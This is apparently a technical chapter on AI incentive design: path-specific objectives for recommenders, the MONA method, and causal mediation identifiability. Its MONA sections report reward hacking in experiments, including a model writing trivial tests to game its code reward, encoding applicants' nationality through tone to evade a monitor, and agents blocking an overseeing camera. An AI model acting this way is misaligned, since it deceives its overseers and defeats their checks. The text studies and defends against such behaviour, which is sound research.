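A designer who finds an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions may want a recommender that earns clicks without polarising people to get them. Rewarding the recommender for good opinions would require someone to specify which political opinions are good. Farquhar and colleagues instead propose an objective that counts clicks except those that come from changing users' opinions. They call it a path-specific objective because it counts an action's effects along only some causal paths. Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler version in 2016, mostly for one-off decisions.

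### Scoring an action

The designer chooses a default action and a variable that the agent should not use as a means. Training then works as follows:

1. Compute the value that the variable would take under the default action.
2. Score each available action by its expected utility with the variable held at that value.
3. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest score.

Step 2 takes the kind of nested counterfactual that the definition of the incentive uses to test an existing objective, and makes it the objective.

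The table below gives the scores for the recommender, with the polarisation probabilities still at 0.8 for political posts and 0.2 for apolitical ones.

| Payoffs | Default posts | Score of political posts | Score of apolitical posts | Choice | Users polarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | None (ordinary objective) | 8.8 | 5.4 | Political | 80% |
| Table A | Apolitical | 5.2 | 5.4 | Apolitical | 20% |
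| Table A | Political | 8.8 | 3.6 | Political | 80% |
| Table B | Apolitical | 8 | 6 | Political | 80% |
| Table C | Apolitical | 9.4 | 5.4 | Political | 80% |

In table A, with apolitical posts as the default, political posts score only the 5.2 clicks they would get from an audience that is 20% polarised. Apolitical posts score 5.4, so the agent switches to them. The designer gives up 3.4 clicks per user, the difference between 8.8 and 5.4.

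Strictly, the objective is an action's path-specific effect relative to the default, which means subtracting the default's 5.4 clicks from each score. Political posts then score −0.2 and apolitical posts 0, but the ranking stays the same.

Carey describes the same objective as a reward for hypothetical clicks, the clicks a user would have made if they had seen "inert" posts that did not change their opinions. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on these clicks, so it still tries to show people things they want to read. Nobody can observe hypothetical clicks directly, so estimating them requires causal assumptions.

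### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues state their main result, Proposition 1, for an agent that acts repeatedly. They divide the state of the world at each step into a delicate part Z, which the agent should not use as a means, and a robust part S. To score one action, they assume a policy for all later actions, which reduces the problem to a single decision.

The proof removes every arrow to Z from the agent's actions and from S, since an action could otherwise affect Z through S. The modified diagram has no directed path from the decision to Z, so by the graph condition there is no instrumental control incentive on Z. The proof then shows that the path-specific objective equals the ordinary utility in the modified model, apart from the constant. In this model, Z takes the value it would have had under the default action, and everything else responds to the actual action.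 An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective is therefore optimal in the modified model, so the modified diagram describes its incentives.

In the recommender's modified model, opinions are always those that apolitical posts would produce. Setting them to the value they would have under another decision changes nothing, so both sides of the inequality in the definition are 5.4.

The recommender loses the incentive because its objective has changed. Political posts still polarise people, and polarised users still click on them more, so a recommender that maximised actual clicks would have the same incentive as before.

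A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a multi-step example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as a suggestion doesn't appeal. The user follows each link to a cat post with probability 0.5. They follow the first panda link with probability only 0.4, but reading that post makes them so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. If the user's fondness for pandas stayed at its original level, they would follow each panda link with probability 0.4, and the five posts would get 0.66 clicks on average. The path-specific objective selects the cat posts because it doesn't count clicks gained by changing the user's tastes.

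### Choosing the default

With political posts as the default in table A, the recommender is scored as if users had the opinions that political posts produce. Apolitical posts score only 3.6 with those users, so the recommender continues to show political posts. Proposition 1 still applies, so the recommender formally has no incentive to control opinion, but it behaves exactly as it did under the ordinary objective.

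Few defaults change the choice in table A. If a share q of users is polarised under the default, political posts score 4 + 6q and apolitical posts score 6 − 3q, so the choice changes to apolitical posts only if q is below 2/9, or about 22%. A default that shows political posts more than about 4% of the time polarises more users than that. A default that chooses at random polarises half of users, so political posts score 7 and apolitical posts score 4.5.

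An apolitical default changes the choice only when political posts would get fewer clicks than apolitical ones without their effect on opinions. Ties aside, this is the condition for subtractive intent. In the earlier variant of table A where apolitical posts average only 5 clicks, political posts would still get more, at 5.2, so the recommender would continue to polarise 80% of users.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default value of the delicate variable:

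- **Policy baseline:** Simulate how the variable would develop under a policy that the designer trusts. They consider this the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- **State baseline:** Use a rule for how the variable normally changes over time.
- **Fixed state:** Keep the variable at a recorded value, such as its initial one. This is reasonable if it would not have changed much anyway.

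Whatever the method, the value must not depend on the agent's action or anything downstream of it, because that would restore the path. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, or the usual guarantees that training converges no longer apply.

In one demonstration of the fixed-state method, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route. The agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective treats the person as staying where they are, so it assigns no reward to the short route and takes the long one.

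In a second version, the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. When that happens, it takes the short route, since the person is no longer in the way, and its average reward rises to 1.43. Under a corrected reward that deducts 11 for pushing someone into the river, it averages 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. The path-specific objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person but doesn't add one to avoid accidents.

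### Delicate variables and stability

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A variable is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with political beliefs, or the designers may be unable to describe the ranking precisely. A law may forbid the reward, as it might for deliberately moving a market price. If the variable is the reward mechanism itself, the agent could disable the reward. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, just as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

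A variable is manipulable if deliberate influence can easily harm it, and stable if side effects are unlikely to harm it. Removing the incentive to influence a manipulable variable deals with deliberate influence, but the result is safe only if the variable is also stable. The researchers compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. They note that stability is hard to prove, although an example can prove a variable unstable.

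Table B gives an example without stability. Clicks depend only on the posts, so there is no incentive for the new objective to remove. The path-specific scores equal the ordinary ones, and the recommender continues to polarise 80% of its users.

A path-specific objective can make a side effect worse. In the earlier example, political posts get 4 clicks from a polarised user and 10 from an unpolarised one. If apolitical posts got 6 clicks from anyone instead of 3, a recommender with the ordinary objective would show apolitical posts, because political posts average only 5.2. With apolitical posts as the default, the path-specific objective scores political posts at 8.8, so the recommender would switch to them. It would then polarise 80% of users instead of 20% and get fewer clicks. The ordinary objective discourages polarisation here because polarised users click less, but the path-specific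 objective ignores that effect.

Armstrong and Gorman argue that an agent with no incentive to control a variable can still influence it systematically. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players in order to sell them weapons. If a new player loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword, the player overrates that sword and buys it. To remove the incentive to influence how players rate weapons, the designers have the program predict purchases from the player's original ranking of them.

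This works if the alternative is an opponent with a plain sword that is just as good. The player learns the same swordplay from either opponent, and only the ranking differs. With the ranking held fixed, the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword, so it gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to it comes to overrate maces and also starts learning to use one. Because the player's ranking of weapons and skills always change together, the program's data never include a player who has learned about maces but kept the original ranking. The data therefore fit equally well whether players buy maces because of the ranking or because of the skill. If the program attributes the purchases to skill, holding the ranking fixed doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps matching players with mace-wielding opponents.

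Rare exceptions could also mislead the program. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks and ignores its power. If the artist is the only player whose skills changed while the ranking did not, the program may base its treatment of everyone on the artist.

The researchers who defined control incentives agreed that side effects remain possible, especially when the variable is correlated with utility. They had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

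The mace example combines two problems. The first is an estimation error, since a program with the wrong explanation is not really optimising the path-specific objective. The second is that an agent can strongly affect a variable it has no incentive to control, and this would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose a recommender has ten posts, and post number n gets n clicks from any user and polarises a user with probability n/10. A recommender trained only to get clicks would always choose post 10, which is also the most polarising. It has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, but it makes the same choice as a recommender trained to polarise people.

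### An early experiment with recommenders

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Its users become more interested in the topics they see, and they visit more often when they get articles they like.

The 2020 experiments compared recommenders given only ordinary training with recommenders that also went through population-based training, which trains many systems in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The replacement step could favour recommenders whose earlier choices had made their users more predictable, even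 though each recommender learned only from immediate results.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it cannot benefit from its own earlier influence. The method worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

The 2022 experiment used 10 types of user and 10 types of article. It ran for 2,000 steps, with a round of selection every 10 steps, and the researchers repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, reasoning that a recommender may legitimately win loyalty by serving people well. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that determined which recommenders to copy. For the default interests, they tried the users' original interests, the interests that random recommendations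 would have produced, and a rule that slightly increases each user's interest in their favourite topic at every step.

All three versions reduced the drift in interests compared with ordinary population-based training, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy was about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping produced less drift at first, because it slowed learning, but more later.

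None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests, because the simulation makes people like what they see. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics repeatedly, so it causes drift whether or not it has an incentive to. Interests in this simulation are therefore not stable. The researchers could not measure whether users ended up better off, because they had no account of which interests people should have. The experiment is an early demonstration with small neural networks in an artificial environment, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be on a real platform.

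### Penalising impact instead

A designer who wants to limit side effects can penalize the agent for moving a variable away from a baseline. This impact penalty and a path-specific objective can have opposite effects on the recommender, so the penalty is not just a stricter version of the objective.

Suppose the agent is penalized 4 clicks for each user whose opinion differs from a baseline, which is the opinion that user would have after apolitical posts. In the first version of the model, political posts change the opinions of 60% of users, so showing them incurs an average penalty of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 clicks per user.

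| Payoffs | Political posts after penalty | Apolitical posts | Choice with penalty | Choice with path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 6.4 | 5.4 | Political | Apolitical |
| Table B | 5.6 | 6 | Apolitical | Political |

The penalty doesn't depend on why opinions change. It outweighs the 2-click advantage of political posts in table B, but not their 3.4-click advantage in table A. The path-specific objective changes the choice only in table A, where the advantage came from polarising people. A penalty above about 5.7 clicks per changed opinion would change the choice in both tables.

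The penalty also creates an instrumental control incentive, as Carey points out, because the agent now gains by keeping the variable near its baseline. In table B, opinions originally had no effect on utility, but the penalty gives the recommender a reason to control them. It shows apolitical posts and gets 6, but if users had the opinions that political posts produce, it would get 6 − 2.4 = 3.6.

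Whether that is desirable depends on the variable. Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the concern is deliberate manipulation, and impact penalties when designers know how a variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from it. One of his examples is a recommender that should actively suppress content from creators who are trying to radicalise users. This would require a fixed baseline, such as users' original opinions. If the baseline were instead the opinions users would have under default posts, outside influences would often change it too, and the recommender would have less reason to resist them.

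Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the first. People change their minds for good reasons, such as new evidence, and a recommender penalized strongly enough for changes in preferences would act to prevent such changes.

### Removing the future from the objective

A path-specific objective requires designers to identify the delicate variables in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead removes the incentive to control any later state. The method is for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. It aims to prevent "multi-step reward hacking", in which an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way the designers did not want.

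Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action to maximise the reward for that step plus all expected later rewards. MONA trains the agent to maximise only the current step's reward, but adds a second reward, called approval, for how useful an overseer expects the action to be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, as long as the overseer can see how each step helps.

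The paper's main theorem compares the control incentives of an ordinary agent and a MONA agent when each takes an action. In the theorem's diagram, the action affects the immediate state, which affects the immediate reward, the approval and the next state. The ordinary agent has control incentives on the immediate state, every later state and all the rewards. The MONA agent has them only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses the graph condition, which rules out the other incentives because later states and rewards no longer lead to anything in the MONA agent's objective. The graph condition shows only which incentives are possible, so the theorem proves that the incentives on later states are absent, but not that the remaining ones are always present.

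MONA leaves some incentives in place, including one to influence approval itself, so an agent may still try to mislead its overseer about the current step. MONA also has no effect on reward hacks that need only one step, such as flattering a user. The researchers therefore advise making steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate.

The theorem is also about the objective, which a training algorithm may not follow exactly. Krueger and colleagues tested agents that were supposed to care only about the current step, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma that each agent played against its past self. Defecting raised the current reward by 0.5 and lowered the next one by 1, so a short-sighted agent should always defect. Agents trained by a simple method did, but many cooperated once the researchers added population-based training. Q-learning, another common method, produced agents that cooperated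 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Those agents rarely changed their action, so cooperating usually coincided with having cooperated a step earlier, and the algorithm credited the current action with reward that came from the earlier one.

### What approval may depend on

The theorem assumes that approval does not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the safest, overseers approve an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. A less restrictive option, which the researchers expect will often be best, is for overseers to judge how useful the action looks without seeing what the agent does next. In the least safe, overseers let the agent finish the task and base their approval on the final reward. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning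 because it restores the path from the action through later states to the objective.

Approval that meets the assumption can still lead to bad behaviour. The paper proves that if approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would expect, a MONA agent is optimal for the original reward. If a hack maximises that reward, the agent will carry it out, despite having no incentive to control any later state. A political default likewise removes the formal incentive of the recommender in table A without changing its behaviour. The method's safety therefore depends on overseers who would not approve of the steps leading to a hack.

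### Three tests of MONA

In the first test, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, thorough or not, and then for the share of those tests that its code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model earned less of the training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers did ten training runs with each method. They had instructed the model to program badly at the start because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

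The second test used invented loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. In the data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

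MONA reached about this limit in five training runs, while ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. A second model checked the summaries for references to nationality and found almost none with either method. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

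The monitor seems to have contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the outcome was much the same. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

The researchers also tested the loan task with approval that depended on outcomes. They passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as approval. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, because a biased summary led the copy to the rewarded decision.

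The third test was Camera Dropbox, a game on a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for twice the reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, while MONA agents pushed in one box as intended. The approval was calculated from the intended behaviour, so it was close to what a perfect overseer would give. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to succeed, though some planning horizons still gave good results without reward hacking. MONA also retrained an agent that initially always blocked the camera.

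The researchers acknowledge that multi-step hacks may still occur under MONA. An agent may take the first step of one because that step happens to look good by itself, and then find the next step rewarding too. They also expect MONA to reduce performance, since overseers will not approve of good moves that they don't understand. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. In 2025 they considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for more capable ones.

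The follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the overseer is a trained model. Heath first checked the data released with the original paper. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent hacked it in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the near-perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

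That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole has little opportunity to block the camera first. Heath acknowledges that the lack of hacking may therefore be due to weak training instead of good oversight, and that longer training could either improve the agent or bring the hacking back.

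## Estimating the effect from data

The calculations so far started from known payoffs and functions, but someone auditing a real recommender has only records of posts, opinions and clicks. From these, the auditor must estimate how many clicks political posts would get from users with the opinions that apolitical posts would have given them. No user is ever in that situation. Pearl describes the same obstacle in the drug and aspirin example. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, we would have to treat the patient, who would then no longer be untreated. Randomising patients into two groups doesn't help, because each patient is still in only one of them.

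The effect may still be identifiable, meaning that one can compute it from the available data under stated causal assumptions.

### The mediation formula

In simple models, Pearl's results give the missing average from ordinary frequencies. Writing p for political posts and a for apolitical posts, the average of U_{O_a} when the recommender shows political posts is

Σ_o E[U | p, o] × P(o | a)

The first factor is the average number of clicks from users who saw political posts and hold opinion o. The second is the share of users with opinion o among those who saw apolitical posts. Statisticians call this the mediation formula.

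Suppose the recommender shows political posts to 1,000 randomly chosen users and apolitical posts to another 1,000, with the results that table A predicts.

| Posts shown | Polarised users | Their average clicks | Unpolarised users | Their average clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 800 | 10 | 200 | 4 |
| Apolitical | 200 | 3 | 800 | 6 |

The formula takes the clicks from the first row and the numbers of users from the second: (200 × 10 + 800 × 4) / 1,000 = 5.2. This matches the earlier result, although the auditor never saw the functions.

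*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) lists four assumptions that are sufficient for the formula. One is consistency, which requires users' recorded opinions and clicks to be the same as if an experimenter had imposed the recorded posts and opinions. Another is positivity, which requires every relevant combination of posts and opinions to occur in the data. A recommender that already follows its optimal policy never shows apolitical posts, so its logs would lack the second row. If political posts polarised everyone, no unpolarised user would have seen them, and we could not estimate the figure of 4 clicks from the data.

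There must also be no unmeasured common causes of posts, opinions and clicks. Randomising the posts does not rule out common causes of opinions and clicks. Suppose half of users are news enthusiasts, who click 10 times on political posts, while the rest click 4 times. Political posts polarise 90% of enthusiasts and 10% of the others, apolitical posts polarise nobody, and opinions have no effect on clicks. Political posts would average 7 clicks with or without their effect on opinions. But the unpolarised users who saw political posts average 4.6 clicks, because most of them are not enthusiasts. The formula therefore gives 4.6 and suggests an incentive that doesn't exist. An auditor who knows which users are enthusiasts can apply the formula to each group separately and average the results, which gives the correct 7.

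The remaining assumption, cross-world independence, is that the opinion a user would hold after apolitical posts is independent of the clicks the same user would make if shown political posts and given some particular opinion. In the recommender's simple graph, this follows from the independence of the exogenous variables, which Everitt and colleagues assume in their models.

### A variable that affects utility in two ways

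In other graphs, independent exogenous variables are not enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, studied decisions that affect a variable W, which affects utility both through X and along a path that avoids X. They call W a "recanting witness" because it must respond to one decision along one path and to a different decision along the other, like a witness who changes their story. In the earlier example, joining the discussion group was such a variable.

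Two small models show the problem. In both, D is 0 or 1, X copies W, and the utility is D, plus 1 if X equals W. In the first model, W is the result of a fair coin toss, which D doesn't affect. In the second, W is the result of the toss when D = 0 and the opposite result when D = 1. Since X always equals W in both models, the utility is 2 when D = 1 and 1 when D = 0, so D = 1 is optimal. The table shows what happens under D = 1 if X takes the value it would have had under D = 0.

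| Model | Coin | W | X under D = 0 | U | U_{X_0} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The second model has an instrumental control incentive on X and the first does not, but no experiment on these variables can distinguish them. X and the utility have the same functions in both models, and W is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the decision. Any experiment that sets some of the variables and records the others therefore gives the same distribution in both. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because each repetition uses a new coin toss. If D = 1 reversed the result of the toss only some of the time, U_{X_0} could average anything between 1 and 2, and the experiments would still give the same distributions.

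The mediation formula's result does not reveal this problem. If nobody has interfered with X, the recorded utility under D = 1 is always 2, so the formula gives 2 for both models. If an experimenter randomises X as well as D, X matches W half the time and the formula gives 1.5, which is wrong for both.

Avin and colleagues prove that a recanting witness always prevents identification in this way, even with data from every possible experiment, unless one makes further assumptions about the functions. In their own pair of models, a path-specific change makes an outcome certain in one and gives it a probability of 5/6 in the other. They also prove that without a recanting witness, experiments are enough to compute the effect if the exogenous variables are independent.

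One medical example concerns AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Experiments can't show how patients on AZT would fare if they took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, because pneumonia affects survival directly as well as through antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

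Linear models are an exception. An auditor who knew that the discussion-group model was linear could estimate its coefficients and recover the effect of −6 clicks through opinion. Without that knowledge, the auditor could not identify U_{O_d}, the value needed to assess a control incentive. According to *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, the other four values in the series that restores the paths one at a time are identifiable if the exogenous variables are independent, but U_{O_d} is not.

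Recent work has made progress on a narrower effect, the decision's direct effect on X, which excludes the route through W. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies this effect when W itself is unobserved. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) gives four ways to use proxy variables to identify it despite unmeasured common causes. In the discussion-group example, the narrower effect is 2 clicks, which omits the 4 clicks that depend on the group's influence on opinion. In the two coin models, it is zero because the decision affects X only through W. This effect therefore can't replace the test for a control incentive.

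Recanting witnesses are common when an agent acts repeatedly, since an action can change a state that affects both the delicate variable and later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the effects in their path-specific objectives cannot be identified from experiments in problems with more than one time step. Their summary of the theorem reverses it, saying that identification fails when there is no recanting witness, but their conclusion follows from the correct version.

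### Independence across two worlds

Cross-world independence is controversial even when there is no recanting witness. The 10 clicks for polarised users in table A is an average, and individual users may differ. Suppose a fifth of users would click 28 times on political posts if polarised and the rest would click 5.5 times, which still averages 10. Suppose also that every unpolarised user clicks 4 times and that political posts polarise a random 80% of users. The loss from removing the posts' effect on opinions then depends on which users are the heavy clickers.

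| Heavy clickers | Average U_{O_a} | Average U | Incentive on opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of users | 5.2 | 8.8 | Yes |
| Exactly the users whom apolitical posts would polarise | 8.8 | 8.8 | No |
| Only users whom apolitical posts would not polarise | 4.3 | 8.8 | Yes |

An experimenter who randomised the posts, or both posts and opinions, would get the same data in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter would need to know both a user's opinion after apolitical posts and the same user's clicks on political posts. If every polarised user clicked exactly 10 times, this uncertainty would disappear and the answer would be 5.2.

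Pearl's assumption that exogenous variables are independent implies the first row. The alternative model that Robins and Richardson discuss assumes independence only between variables that can occur together under one intervention, so it allows all three. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that randomisation cannot enforce cross-world independence and that no data can falsify it. Randomising opinions too would break any link between opinions and clicks, but *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) points out that this would hide the effect of the treatment on the mediator, which is half of what one wants to measure.

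The statistician Philip Dawid has long criticized counterfactuals that no experiment can check. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), which he co-wrote, argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone could carry out the interventions in practice.

Pearl holds that analysts can justify such independence only by reasoning about the causal structure. For the recommender, this means assuming that no outside factor influences both opinions and clicks. The second row of the table violates this assumption, because whatever makes some users susceptible to apolitical posts also makes them click heavily on political ones. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an analyst may rule out a common cause that no experiment could detect, though many analysts do so in practice. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators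 are left-censored* (2026) calls cross-world independence the most heavily criticised of the assumptions, but reports that natural effects are still widely used to describe how a treatment works.

Analysts who reject the assumption can calculate bounds instead. In the example above, the average of U_{O_a} lies between 4.3 and 8.8, so the data are consistent with no incentive. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) says that the bounds Robins and Richardson derived for the pure direct effect are valid but may be wider than necessary.

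Nabi and Benkeser suggest looking for a trait that exists before the decision and determines what the mediator would be under the alternative. One of their examples is a programme that chlorinates drinking water. If, without chlorination, bacteria would reach a household's tap exactly when there is contamination upstream, then checking upstream shows whether they would have reached the tap without the programme. Their conditions also require the decision to move the mediator in only one direction. The first grouping of the recommender's users meets this condition, because political posts polarise some users and depolarise none. The other grouping doesn't, because a fifth of users would be polarised by apolitical posts but not by political ones. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that suitable traits exist in most settings.

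### Random draws instead of each user's own value

Another response is to estimate a different quantity, the interventional effect, which replaces each user's counterfactual opinion with one drawn at random from the opinions that users hold after apolitical posts. Under political posts, this gives 5.2 clicks in all three rows of the table above, because the result no longer depends on which users would have held which opinions. Identifying the interventional effect doesn't require cross-world independence, and it is still possible with a recanting witness if the data include that variable and the other common causes.

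But it can miss a control incentive. In both coin models, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either decision. Drawing X at random from its distribution under D = 0 therefore gives the same average utility, 1.5, as drawing it from its distribution under D = 1. The interventional effect through X is zero in both models, although the second has a control incentive. Drawing X at random also lowers utility, since leaving X alone would give 2.

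Miles proves that the opposite error is also possible, since the interventional effect can be nonzero even when the treatment affects nobody's outcome through the mediator. Suppose half of the recommender's users have fixed opinions, and half of these are polarised. On political posts, the polarised users in this group click 10 times and the rest of the group 4. Political posts polarise all of the remaining users and apolitical posts none, but these users click 8 times on political posts whether or not they are polarised. Removing the posts' influence on opinions would change nobody's clicks, so there is no control incentive.

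In this population, 75% of users are polarised after political posts and 25% after apolitical ones. When shown political posts, users with fixed opinions average 8.5 clicks if they are assigned random opinions from the distribution that follows political posts, and 5.5 if the opinions come from the one that follows apolitical posts. Averaged over all users, the interventional effect is a loss of 1.5 clicks, all of which comes from assigning new opinions to users whose opinions the posts could not have changed.

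Drawing opinions separately for each kind of user would remove the error here, but only if the auditor could tell the two kinds apart. In Miles's proof, the difference between people comes from the random input of a variable that the treatment also affects. The effect can then come close to 1/4 for an outcome that is either 0 or 1. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) notes that the effect in such an example would be zero only if one observed and accounted for that random input.

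VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen anticipated the objection in 2017, arguing that it applies only in an extremely unusual setting, where the people whose mediator responds to treatment are entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that ruling this out requires a further assumption. Even under one such assumption, when all the individual effects have the same sign, an interventional effect can have the opposite sign. An auditor could then mistake a harmful influence on utility for a beneficial one.

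### Splitting the decision

Sometimes an experimenter can produce the required combination directly. In the earlier café example, someone chooses a café, goes there and tells a friend to come. To find out what would happen if the friend went wherever the other message leads, the person can send that message and still go to the chosen café.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample in this way. The technique, called counterfactual randomisation, sends a different value of a variable to some of the mechanisms it affects and the original value to the others. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies what else one can compute from the resulting data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) treats whether such experiments are feasible as a separate question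 from whether the counterfactual is well defined.

For the recommender, the experiment would have to let apolitical posts shape users' opinions while political posts produce their clicks. This is difficult because users form opinions and click in response to the same screen. The recommender could instead show apolitical posts for a few weeks, then switch to political posts and count clicks before opinions change again. If the first period affected later clicks only through opinions, this would give the correct average in each row of the table of heavy clickers. Boredom or a new habit carried over from the first period would bias the result.

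This technique does not work for the coin models. In U_{X_0}, the value of W under D = 1 enters the utility directly, while its value under D = 0 determines X, and both values must come from the same toss. Sending two values of D to different places is not enough, because there is only one W for D to affect.

Separable effects also rely on splitting the decision, but into components that could exist as separate treatments. One component must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and the other only through other paths. Nabi and Benkeser consider this assumption reasonable in carefully engineered cases, such as a vaccine trial that separates the ingredients that produce immunity from those that cause reactions. This split resembles the two copies of the decision that Everitt, Fox and colleagues used to explain control incentives, except that someone must be able to say what each copy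 would be in practice.

### Simulation and inferred preferences

The problem disappears if the designer knows the functions. Farquhar and colleagues note that path-specific effects are identifiable in a simulated environment, where the designer can assume the necessary independence. The designer can then evaluate the nested counterfactual step by step, as in the earlier examples. This gives 2 for the first coin model and 1 for the second.

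A simulator fitted to real data is less informative. Both coin models would fit perfectly, so the programmer's choice of how to generate W would determine whether an incentive seemed to exist. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes making such choices explicit by separating the part of a model that experiments can typically test from the counterfactual part, which the analyst must choose. An auditor could then hold the testable part fixed and check whether the incentive remains under different choices of the counterfactual part.

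For recommenders, the mediator itself is also hard to observe. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the obstacles to using their method, and cite *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) as a promising start. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on users' past interactions to infer their hidden preferences and predict how these would change under a new recommender. They tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

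Inferring opinions from clicks requires assumptions about how the two are related, since average clicks alone do not show whether opinions affect them. A record of many interactions helps, because if users with different histories respond differently to the same posts, the earlier posts may have changed something about them. Surveys could provide a separate measure of opinion. Either kind of evidence could supply variables missing from an auditor's data, but even perfect measurements of every variable in the two coin models cannot distinguish them.

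## How the answer depends on the model

An instrumental control incentive is defined relative to a model of a decision-maker. The modeller chooses the variables, marks one as the decision and at least one as the utility, and specifies the functions that connect them. Two people can model the same recommender system differently and so disagree about whether it has an incentive to polarise its users. Experiments can settle some of these disagreements, but others depend on what counts as the decision-maker.

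### An arrow that the outcomes do not reveal

Suppose political posts polarise every user and apolitical posts polarise nobody. Users click 10 times after political posts and 6 times after apolitical ones. In one model, posts affect opinions and only opinions affect clicks. In the other, posts affect opinions and clicks separately, and opinions do not affect clicks.

| | Clicks depend on opinion | Clicks depend on posts |
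|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 10 | 10 |
| Apolitical posts | 6 | 6 |
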